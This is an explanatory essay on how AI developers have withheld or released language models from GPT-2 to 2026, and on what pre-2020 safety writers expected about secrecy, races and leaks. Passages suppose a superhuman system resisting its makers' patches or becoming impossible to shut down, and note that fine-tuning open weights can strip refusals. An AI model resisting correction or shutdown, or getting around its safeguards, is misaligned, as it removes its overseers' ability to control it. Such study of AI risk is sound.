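# Withholding Capable Language Models: What the AI Safety Community Expected Before 2020 and What Happened

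## What a developer can withhold, and how early expectations are judged

An AI developer can withhold a system's trained model, code, data or methods from outsiders, or prevent them from using the system. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco research company, announced GPT-2, a system that writes text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called the decision unusual because AI researchers normally shared their trained models freely.

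By then, a small community of researchers and writers had spent years on the choice OpenAI faced that day. They asked when a developer should keep a system far more capable than GPT-2 private, who should have access to it, and how rivals, governments and the public would respond. Later events provide a rough test of their answers. OpenAI sold access to models whose workings it kept secret. A model Meta meant for researchers leaked within about a week, and the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away a strong one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model it had no plans to offer to the general public.

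### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the sequence and running the program again produces sentences and eventually pages. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes the LLaMA model in similar terms. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, says the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text.

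The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them and the largest LLaMA has 65 billion. The weights start out random. The training code runs a passage of the training data through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Over a training run, this lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens.

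Training a language model produces a set of files containing its weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the files has the trained model without having paid to train it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text. OpenAI's staff fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI (2022) explained that it made ChatGPT by further training a model in the GPT-3.5 series on sample conversations and on people's rankings of rival answers. One aim was for the model to refuse inappropriate requests. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it to stop refusing.

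Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts what a developer can release into the model itself, material for studying its risks (such as the training data and test results), and material for reproducing it (such as a technical paper and the training code). A developer can release some of these and withhold others. In February 2019 OpenAI released a paper on GPT-2, along with a much smaller version of the model and its sampling code, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. Four years later OpenAI let any paying subscriber use GPT-4, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method.

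Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used the word "closure" for keeping ideas, code and models inside a project. Closure concerns knowledge of how to build a system, which is separate from limits on who may use it. GPT-4, for example, was very widely used despite a great deal of closure.

### Degrees of release

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed." *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the pair a false dichotomy, and Solaiman counts six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Five levels are enough to compare the decisions made since 2019: undisclosed, internal use only, vetted partners, hosted access and open weights. These leave out staged release, which Solaiman counts as a level, because it is a timetable. The developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model, with time between steps to look for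 harm.

Outsiders do not know that an undisclosed system exists, and Solaiman notes that at the extreme, neither do most of the developer's own staff. Outsiders therefore cannot use the system, test it or object to it. The developer has nothing to take back, but announcing the system would carry a risk because it could not be undone. Once rivals learn that such a system works, they know it is worth attempting.

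A company may instead disclose a model but reserve its use for its own staff. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher both began this way, and the public saw only what the developers chose to show. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, also comes before most public releases. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A company can end internal use at any time, but outsiders have little way of knowing what happens during it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that companies may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints, but acknowledges that this is speculation because outsiders cannot see those systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix faults in released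 products, while internal use brings no such pressure.

When a developer shares a model with vetted partners, its control over the model depends on whether it hands over the weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that four research partners received GPT-2 under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to researchers it approved case by case. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan about a week after the offer opened. Users posted copies on other sites, and Meta filed takedown requests.

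Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) let eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. They used the model through Anthropic's own service and those of large cloud companies. Because Anthropic kept the weights, a partner can misuse the model or share a password but can't leak the model itself.

Hosted access extends the same arrangement to customers or to everyone. People use the model on the developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send text and receive an answer. They can build products on it and, where the developer allows, fine-tune it. They cannot inspect the weights, but they can sometimes deduce details the developer has not disclosed. Solaiman mentions that outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API by testing them.

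The developer can watch what customers do and cut them off. OpenAI (2020) gave this as one of three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API. The others were revenue and the difficulty smaller firms would have running such a large model themselves. OpenAI (2024) pointed to state-backed hackers whose use of its models it had disrupted with Microsoft. If those hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI.

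A developer can revoke hosted access to a model within hours, and a government can force it to do so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a US government order that barred it from giving any foreign national access. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company switched the model off for all users that night. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic promised in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), to begin restoring access the next day.

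A developer can revoke access to a model, but users keep the answers they have already collected. Rivals can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation.

Hosting also lets a developer withhold individual abilities. According to Anthropic, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On Fable 5, separate classifiers detect requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model.

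An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model under the MIT License, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use and modification. People with sufficient hardware can run such a model privately, study its internal workings and retrain it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that nobody can recall the weights and that users can get around the built-in safeguards. Some developers also publish the training data and all the code, which makes a model "fully open" in the stricter sense.

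### Eight release decisions, 2019 to 2026

ChatGPT's launch date below comes from a press account that Willison (2023) quotes.

| Date | Model | Developer | Who could use it at launch | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Anyone, but only the smallest of four versions | Larger versions, dataset, training code |
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 API | OpenAI | Approved customers, on OpenAI's servers | Weights |
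| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | The public, free of charge, on OpenAI's servers | Weights |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Approved researchers, who received the weights | Weights, from everyone else |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Paying subscribers, on OpenAI's servers | Weights, size, hardware, data, training method |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Anyone, with weights to download | Training data |
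| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Vetted partners, through hosted access | Weights, and use by the general public |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | The public, through hosted access | Weights, and most help with hacking, biology and chemistry |

Some of these positions did not last. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, and LLaMA's restriction to researchers held for about a week. The public record also understates complete withholding, because a developer that kept a model entirely secret would leave no date to list.

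### The people who held the expectations

Much of the writing on withholding before 2020 came from four places. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, studied how to make very capable AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on risks to humanity as a whole. OpenAI, founded in 2015, had its own safety and policy staff. Many people in and around these organisations argued in public on LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

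People in the AI safety community disagreed about openness. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described the split in *Clopen AI* (2016). Some feared that secrecy would let one company or organisation decide the values of a system as capable as a human being, while others feared that people would misuse such a system if its developers published it. Krakovna wanted a compromise in which developers would decide separately whether to release papers, data and code. The community therefore had no single view for events to confirm or refute, and a prediction from one camp should not count for or against another.

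Some of the people whose early expectations are judged here also shaped what happened later. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 post, later co-founded Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview seven years after that post.

### Forecasts, recommendations and assumptions

An expectation can be a forecast (what a writer said would happen), a recommendation (what a writer said should happen) or an assumption (what a writer took for granted). The GPT-2 post contains all three, often a few lines apart.

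OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a forecast: "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". A forecast can be checked against events only if it is definite enough, and this one gives no date, amount or probability. Without a date, even if publishing has not yet fallen, the reduction could still come later.

Probabilities also matter because a forecast that says only that an event "may" happen cannot be given a Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

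OpenAI later made a strict forecast when its staff predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computation spent on training and c is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. They fitted the three constants to smaller models, which used up to 10,000 times less computation, and finalized the prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at partial results. The prediction was close to the actual loss. They also registered predictions for a set of programming problems before training ended, and these were definite enough to show that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

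Few early writers on withholding gave dates or probabilities, and vague claims are easy to read as correct in hindsight. A fair test is whether events moved in the direction a writer named, and for the reason the writer gave. In its charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The company did publish far less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2, but its predicted reason was only partly right, since the GPT-4 report cites the "competitive landscape" as well as safety.

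Recommendations have to be judged differently from predictions. The GPT-2 post urged governments to consider monitoring the spread and effects of AI more systematically, which might have been good advice even if every government had ignored it. We can ask whether anyone followed a recommendation, what drawbacks it had for them, and what happened where nobody did, but the answers are rarely clear. For example, by November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had found minimal evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2, which is what we would expect whether the caution had worked or there had been little danger to begin with.

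Developers sometimes turn advice into a promise, which outsiders can check more easily. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises to add safeguards or not to release the model. By 2024 OpenAI had promised not to deploy a model that it rated "High" or "Critical" for risk unless safeguards lowered the rating to "Medium".

Assumptions are the hardest to catch because writers rarely defend them. Krakovna's list of technical information includes papers, data and source code but not weights, and she treats the code, which anyone with enough computing power could run, as the dangerous part. A language model's code does little without its weights, and most of the later disputes were about weights. An argument for caution can still hold despite an error like this, but the error changes what the caution should apply to. To judge an assumption,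 one asks whether it was true and how much of the argument depended on it.

Six expectations matter most for comparing the early writing with what developers did, and they are of mixed kinds.

1. Developers would close up as their systems grew more capable. This is a forecast, and the test is what leading developers publish and release now compared with 2019.
2. Closing would mean secrecy or a vetted few, not mass use. Here an assumption does most of the work, namely that a system too dangerous to publish is also one that the public will not be using.
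3. A leak or an open release would let others match the leader. The useful measure is the replication lag, the time between the announcement of a withheld model and the public availability of a comparable one.
4. Competition would remove the option to wait. Evidence for this forecast has to show developers releasing sooner than they wished because of rivals, and companies seldom admit to that.
5. One laboratory's restraint would become a publication norm, a shared expectation among researchers about what to publish and what to hold back. OpenAI offered GPT-2 as an experiment that might help bring one about, so this is partly a recommendation; what counts is who followed, and for how long.
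6. An early warning would start a serious public debate. Headlines alone would not satisfy this one, since the GPT-2 post hoped for a considered discussion of when to release models and code.

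## What safety writers argued about secrecy before GPT-2

The first four of these expectations came from arguments safety writers made between 2015 and 2018. Most of those writers were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence rather than programs like GPT-2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human.

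Safety writers had two separate reasons for secrecy. Some feared that published research would help careless developers catch up with careful ones, and others feared that criminals and propagandists would use whatever developers published. A developer worried about rivals has to hide how a system works, but one worried about criminals can let people use the system as long as it keeps the files private and monitors what users do.

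### The careful developer and the careless one

The argument about rivals reached a wide audience in December 2015, when OpenAI announced its founding and promised to share its work. Sam Altman, who co-chaired the organisation with Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Within a week, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex.

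Levy had asked what would stop a "Dr. Evil" from using OpenAI's work. Alexander thought this was the wrong person to worry about, because if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, he wrote, that would be better than we have any right to expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed system could destroy the human race and will test his own for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about the danger and wants to finish first.

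Alexander argued that Dr. Amoral would win any fair race, because skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good could win only if the best researchers saw the danger and joined his team. Even then, the team might work out how to build a superintelligence but hold off building it until the safety work was complete. If it had been publishing its results, Dr. Amoral could download them, run them on a supercomputer and finish first. Alexander concluded that with open research, the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

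He attached two conditions to this. The first was a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI too fast for anyone to react. His example was a machine that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. The second was that such a system would be hard to control. When Google Maps tells a driver to go over a cliff, Google patches the program, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. Tests on the cow-level version would also reveal little about the superhuman one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble.

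Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because the main worry would then be who owned the AI. He thought that worry was much smaller than the danger of AI that improved quickly and was hard to control. He argued that governments break up monopolies, and that a company could overpower a government only in a hard takeoff, where its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond.

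Alexander's evidence for a hard takeoff was mostly an analogy with evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He guessed that once researchers had the basic principles, the rest might be a matter of simulating more neurons. The analogy is weak evidence about software, and the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 don't fit a hard takeoff, but he was right that size would matter a great deal. He also assumed that Dr. Amoral would already own the supercomputer and lack only the plans. In 2026 he explained where he thought the essay went wrong.

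### Why a close race makes it hard to pause

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, analyzed the question raised by the story and reached a more hesitant conclusion. He defined openness as releasing all relevant source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly.

If developers all share their algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so Bostrom expected more teams to be able to run something close to the best system in the world. Openness would help small teams in particular. In a toy model, he supposed that building advanced AI takes k key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. Someone working alone for y years then finds a particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k with probability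 pᵏ. For a team of n people who pool their work, the probability for each idea rises to q = 1 − e^(−rny), so the team is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

If r is 0.01, the work lasts ten years and the system needs three ideas, a lone researcher has about a 0.086% chance of success and a team of ten has about a 25% chance. The team is roughly 290 times as likely to succeed. If other people have already published two of the three ideas, the chances rise to 9.5% and 63%, and the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why secrecy favours large organisations and why publishing lets a newcomer win by adding one last insight.

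Bostrom thought a close race between developers would be dangerous because some safety measures might depend on the details of the finished system and so could not be built beforehand. He imagined a developer whose AI works but who needs six more months to design, implement and test a way of controlling it. A developer with a two-year lead can take the six months, but one with a three-month lead would lose it to a rival who might skip the safety work.

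The number of rivals matters, as well as how close they are. Suppose each team independently has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three teams and 88% with twenty. Bostrom made the same point without figures, and added that a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

He saw the same problem where making a system safe makes it perform worse. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use the safe one without being overtaken. The handicap might last only until someone finds a better method, but the developer has to stay ahead until then.

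Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. He thought it would make a small group less likely to gain control of the future, and would let outsiders examine a system. Outside scrutiny, he thought, might improve safety more than performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He recommended openness about safety techniques almost without reservation, and generally favored openness about a project's goals and governance.

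Openness about what a system can do was a harder case. It would help governments and the public prepare. But Bostrom cited a model of an AI race, which he had published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which developers take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, even if they learn nothing technical. On that reasoning, a company that announces a powerful AI system but refuses to release it may still speed up the race.

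Bostrom's assessment of openness also depended on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the human population dies every year, so people who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want advanced AI soon, and openness probably speeds it up a little. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction, and Bostrom thought a tighter race to develop AI would be bad from their perspective. He described all of this as tentative.

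### Starting open and closing later

In 2017, Bostrom argued that a developer could benefit from openness early on and turn to secrecy when the critical period arrived. He reasoned that if dangerous AI was still far off, whatever developers released would have spread widely by the time it mattered, even if they had kept it secret.

He noticed that this plan undermined one of the main reasons to want openness, the hope that nobody would monopolise advanced AI. A developer can reassure people about that only by making a promise it cannot later break, because if it keeps the option of closing, outsiders have no reason to think it will share the valuable part. Anyone who trusted OpenAI's early openness as a guarantee overlooked this problem.

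In a footnote, Bostrom also questioned whether a project should start open and close later. He argued that because publication is permanent, moving from closed to open may be easier than the reverse, and a project that starts open may give up an option it would later want.

It is also hard for a laboratory to stop publishing because researchers want papers and conference talks to build their reputations with colleagues and future employers. Bostrom thought this motive was especially strong in the most capable young researchers, who gain the most from showing their ability. A laboratory that hopes to hire them has a selfish reason to be open, whatever it thinks is best for humanity. By the same logic, the first laboratory to stop publishing would risk losing its best researchers to laboratories that still published.

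Bostrom also worried that a culture of openness, or public commitments that a developer could not easily withdraw, might persist into the period when openness became dangerous. He saw an advantage in such lasting commitments too. If every developer expected to share in the benefits of advanced AI no matter who built it first, each would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. A commitment to openness would therefore make the race closer but give developers less to lose by not winning it, and Bostrom did not say which effect would be larger.

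### OpenAI's early plan to close

OpenAI's founders had discussed becoming less open a year before Bostrom's paper appeared. Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes company correspondence, published a message in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, pointed Musk to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, sent the other founders a response to the essay in which he largely agreed with it.

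Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He read the "Open" in OpenAI as a promise that everyone would benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, which accused it of abandoning its mission.

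In the body of that post, OpenAI's quotation stops just before a parenthesis that Willison (2024) includes, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Bostrom would describe the same motive in 2017, and it makes OpenAI's early openness look more like a temporary hiring policy than a principle.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was being sued, so the selection favours its side. But Sutskever wrote his email in 2016, and it reduces the credit due to the forecast that developers would become less open, because he and his colleagues could make that happen themselves. When OpenAI later published less, it was partly carrying out a plan, which is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct prediction by an outsider. The plan was not entirely secret, since Greg Brockman, another founder,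 said in the same month as Sutskever's email that OpenAI's mission was fixed and that everything else, including openness, was a tactic.

### Dividing the secrets

In August 2016, Krakovna proposed a compromise between openness and secrecy. She distinguished strategic information, such as a developer's goals, forecasts and ethics board, from technical information. Like Bostrom, whose draft she had read, she thought developers could safely share most strategic information.

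She suggested a rough ranking of technical information by danger. Researchers need papers and data, and rivals have trouble rebuilding a working system from them because much depends on settings that the original team found by trial and error. Complete code for an AGI was more dangerous, because once someone ran it, the system might be impossible to shut down.

But withholding all code was impractical, since researchers wanted recognition and needed to check each other's results. Krakovna proposed publishing part of it. An AI system has an objective function, which scores its performance, and separate optimisation code, which adjusts the system to raise the score. A developer could release the objective function and keep the optimisation code secret. The public would see what the system was designed to achieve without learning how to build it.

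This works only if the objective shows what the system will do. A language model's objective shows very little of this, because nearly every developer starts from the same published one, predicting the next token. The behaviour people care about comes from the data and later fine-tuning.

Krakovna also proposed that the leading companies write joint guidelines on what to share. She admitted that nobody could easily verify whether a company followed them, but saw little harm in having them.

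### Yudkowsky's closed project

Yudkowsky wanted something much stricter. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes what a project would need before anyone should trust it to build AGI. He wrote it in 2017, but MIRI left it unpublished for five years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the staff had long wanted to release it but never produced a revised version they liked.

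The project would need to keep its research closed and maintain strong operational security. It would run the system in an air-gapped server room, with no connection to outside networks. It would also need a lead of a year or more over its competitors. A leak would be fatal because whoever received the code could run it at once without precautions, ending the project's lead.

In a strategy summary that it did share in 2017, which Bensinger quotes, MIRI explained what the lead was for. MIRI expected that AGI might cause a catastrophe within a few decades and that many groups would eventually be able to build it. One careful project building AGI first would not by itself end that danger. Before a rival caught up, the project would have to build the least capable AGI that could do the job, make it safe, and use it for a limited set of scientific and engineering tasks that would protect the world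 from other groups' AGI.

A year may not have been enough even by MIRI's own account, since it warned in the same summary that most kinds of AGI could not be made safe after the fact "without long, multi-year delays". MIRI therefore hoped to steer researchers towards designs people could understand from the beginning, so that less work would remain at the end. It did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

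Yudkowsky was describing a machine for one emergency, kept in an air-gapped room where it could not answer questions from the public. People who apply his requirements to a commercial chatbot are using them for a product he did not have in mind. The requirements still matter for expectations about withholding, because they show what keeping a system closed meant to the writer with the strictest view of it.

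### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI partly followed its own advice in November 2018, when its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit to safety.

MIRI was working on what Soares called deconfusion, which meant finding concepts clear enough to think about advanced AI without talking nonsense. It had no powerful model to withhold, and Soares said its new methods would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. He worried about what the concepts might lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds that does not make computers faster, and MIRI could safely publish those. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat on its own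 but helped people invent the machine learning that can. Since nobody can tell in advance which kind an idea will turn out to be, Soares preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

Soares also gave a psychological reason for secrecy. MIRI's researchers were shying away from ideas that might be dangerous, because each one would need a lot of thought before they could discuss it in public. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much, because people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose.

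Soares was frank about the costs, which he expected to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers.
- It would no longer speed up the work of outsiders by sharing insights as they arose.
- Visitors and researchers elsewhere could give it less feedback.
- Donors would have less visible work on which to judge it.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

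He promised to work on the hiring problem, was not very worried about slowing outsiders down, and expected MIRI to suffer the remaining drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had stopped MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and had decided to leave public persuasion to others, so the drawbacks were easier to accept.

Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would be useful because it would generate data about the consequences.

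Soares had expected MIRI's secrecy policy to speed up its research considerably, but in 2022 Bensinger wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past research efforts had failed, and that MIRI now put more hope in candid public discussion. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since the problem was hard and MIRI was small. But outsiders could not examine the unpublished work and judge for themselves, a drawback that Soares's list only partly covers.

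### The separate argument from misuse

All the writers so far worried about a system that escapes human control. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) instead covered only deliberate harm by people, using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It expressly excluded the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. The report came out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included Clark and Amodei, and came from OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge University, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere.

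Their argument was that human labour limits many attacks, so AI could make attacks more common without a hard takeoff or a superintelligence. Writing a convincing fraudulent email to a particular victim requires time-consuming research, so most criminals send crude messages to thousands of people instead. AI that did the research and writing would let them send convincing messages to just as many people. Because each attack would take less labour, there would be more attackers and more victims. Their argument extended to politics, where AI could write fake news stories automatically and aim persuasive messages at the people most likely to believe them. A year later, OpenAI gave very similar reasons for withholding GPT-2.

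Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication, as computer security researchers do when they give a company time to fix a flaw before revealing it. They offered several possible methods as questions for further study. One was a pre-publication risk assessment, in which someone would examine research for possible misuse and decide how much of it to release. Biotechnology already had such reviews, but they were unsure whether AI was ready for them, since nobody yet knew which kinds of research mattered most for security.

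They also described "central access licensing", in which customers use a capability as a service without seeing the technical details. Companies were already selling image recognition this way. The authors wondered whether this arrangement could permit "widespread use of a given capability" while making misuse harder. They also asked how long it would last, because computing power, data and expertise would spread until more people could build such tools themselves. This was an early description of hosted access as a safety measure, more than two years before OpenAI offered GPT-3 in this way.

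Another suggestion was to share dangerous results only with organisations that met certain standards of security and ethics. The example given was AI research on hacking, which trusted groups could use to find flaws in software. Eight years later, Anthropic's Project Glasswing closely matches this description.

The paper forecast that developers and regulators would increasingly limit access to powerful AI as its dangers became obvious, perhaps after an attack or a scandal. It also forecast that limiting the spread of code would not fully prevent misuse on its own, because some people would ignore the limits and well-funded attackers would steal what they wanted. It warned companies against citing misuse when their real motive was to protect themselves from competitors, and argued that anyone who became less open should explain why in public so that others could judge the reasons.

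A leak matters less in this argument than in Yudkowsky's, where a single failure could not be undone. If a text generator leaks, some additional fraud happens, and people can respond with better filters and more caution about what they read. Even a short delay gives defenders time, so imperfect secrecy can still be worthwhile.

OpenAI drew on both arguments in its charter, published in April 2018. It expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less, but also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice to be open about safety and careful with the rest. OpenAI had also changed its 2015 promise. It now committed to spreading the benefits of AGI, and did not mention giving everyone the technology.

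In its charter, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If every developer kept such a promise, the leader could take Bostrom's six months without losing anything. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it also wrote in the charter that it must stay at the cutting edge to have any influence.

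### The case for openness

Musk and Altman had thought about misuse before they promised to share everything. In the interview with Levy, which Alexander quotes at length, Altman compared AI with human society, where most people are good and together hold back the few who are not. He thought many AIs would similarly restrain the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or if the wrong person controlled it. Musk added that he wanted AI to be widespread and tied to the will of individuals. Altman also doubted that secrecy worked. He asked who would choose between Google, the American government and the Chinese government if only one party could have the technology.

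That last question is a strong one, and the advocates of closure never properly answered it. Yudkowsky required trustworthy people to be in charge of the project, but that requirement is no help in finding them. The claim that many AIs would keep each other in check is weaker. Bostrom pointed out that competition among many humans did not protect the other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might also share a flaw and fail together, so openness could undermine the diversity the argument depends on.

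Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions possessed, so Alexander's Dr. Amoral could download the plans but not run them. He thought a sudden jump in power was unlikely because the winner of the race would already be using its computers efficiently, and because a system needs time to learn from the world. He also argued that a secret project on this scale would be hard to hide from a government looking for it.

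Hibbard also disagreed with Musk and Altman's vision. He expected a few very large AIs to shape everyone's lives, because the first ones would earn money that paid for further improvements. He wanted openness so that the public could inspect those few, and he asked of Alexander's hero, "how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" He feared above all that free services would covertly persuade users in conversation on behalf of paying clients. He recalled that Volkswagen had used trade secrecy to conceal that its emissions software did not do what the company claimed.

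Hibbard's point about computing power was the best objection to the race argument before 2020. It challenges Alexander's assumption that whoever has the plans can build the machine. Hibbard's remedy is less convincing, because it needs "overwhelming public opinion" against secret AI projects and governments willing to act on it. He hoped to create that opinion but gave little reason to expect it.

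### The first four expectations as their authors stated them

**Developers would share less as capability rose.** OpenAI predicted this in its charter. Brundage and colleagues also predicted it in their report, and they expected limits on access in general, not only on publication. Sutskever planned to share less. Yudkowsky recommended secrecy and in effect made it a condition, since he thought a project that could not keep its work secret should not build AGI at all. Bostrom only described secrecy as an option. None of them named a level of capability at which developers would start to share less.

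**Writers assumed that a closed AI system would be kept secret or limited to a vetted few, not opened to mass use.** Almost nobody argued for this. Alexander's Dr. Good holds off building his system, and Yudkowsky's project keeps its system in a sealed room. Advocates of openness assumed the same when they treated giving people AI as the same thing as giving away the code. Brundage and colleagues were the clear exception, because they discussed central access licensing, which lets people use a system without having its code. Sutskever came close when he distinguished the fruits of AI from the science, but he was talking about a time after AI had been built.

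**A leak or an open release would let others match the leader.** Bostrom predicted that if algorithms were shared, more teams would come close to the front, but differences in computing power and data would still separate them. Alexander and Yudkowsky assumed that others could match the leader, and much of their argument depended on it. Nobody in this debate estimated how long catching up would take. If a rival with the plans needs another two years and several billion dollars, a leak is a setback, but the careful developer may still have time to finish.

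**Competition would remove the option to wait.** Bostrom's paper also made this forecast conditionally and cautiously, saying that in a tight race, pausing "could be impossible" without giving up the lead. Others thought the race had already begun. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was heating up, and he suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first.

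Altman's and Bostrom's reasons lead to different predictions, which can be checked against later events. Bostrom blamed openness for the tight race, so if he was right, developers who kept their methods secret should have gained some time to pause. Altman expected a race whether or not anyone published, so secrecy would gain a developer very little time.

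## The GPT-2 decision and the misuse it was meant to prevent

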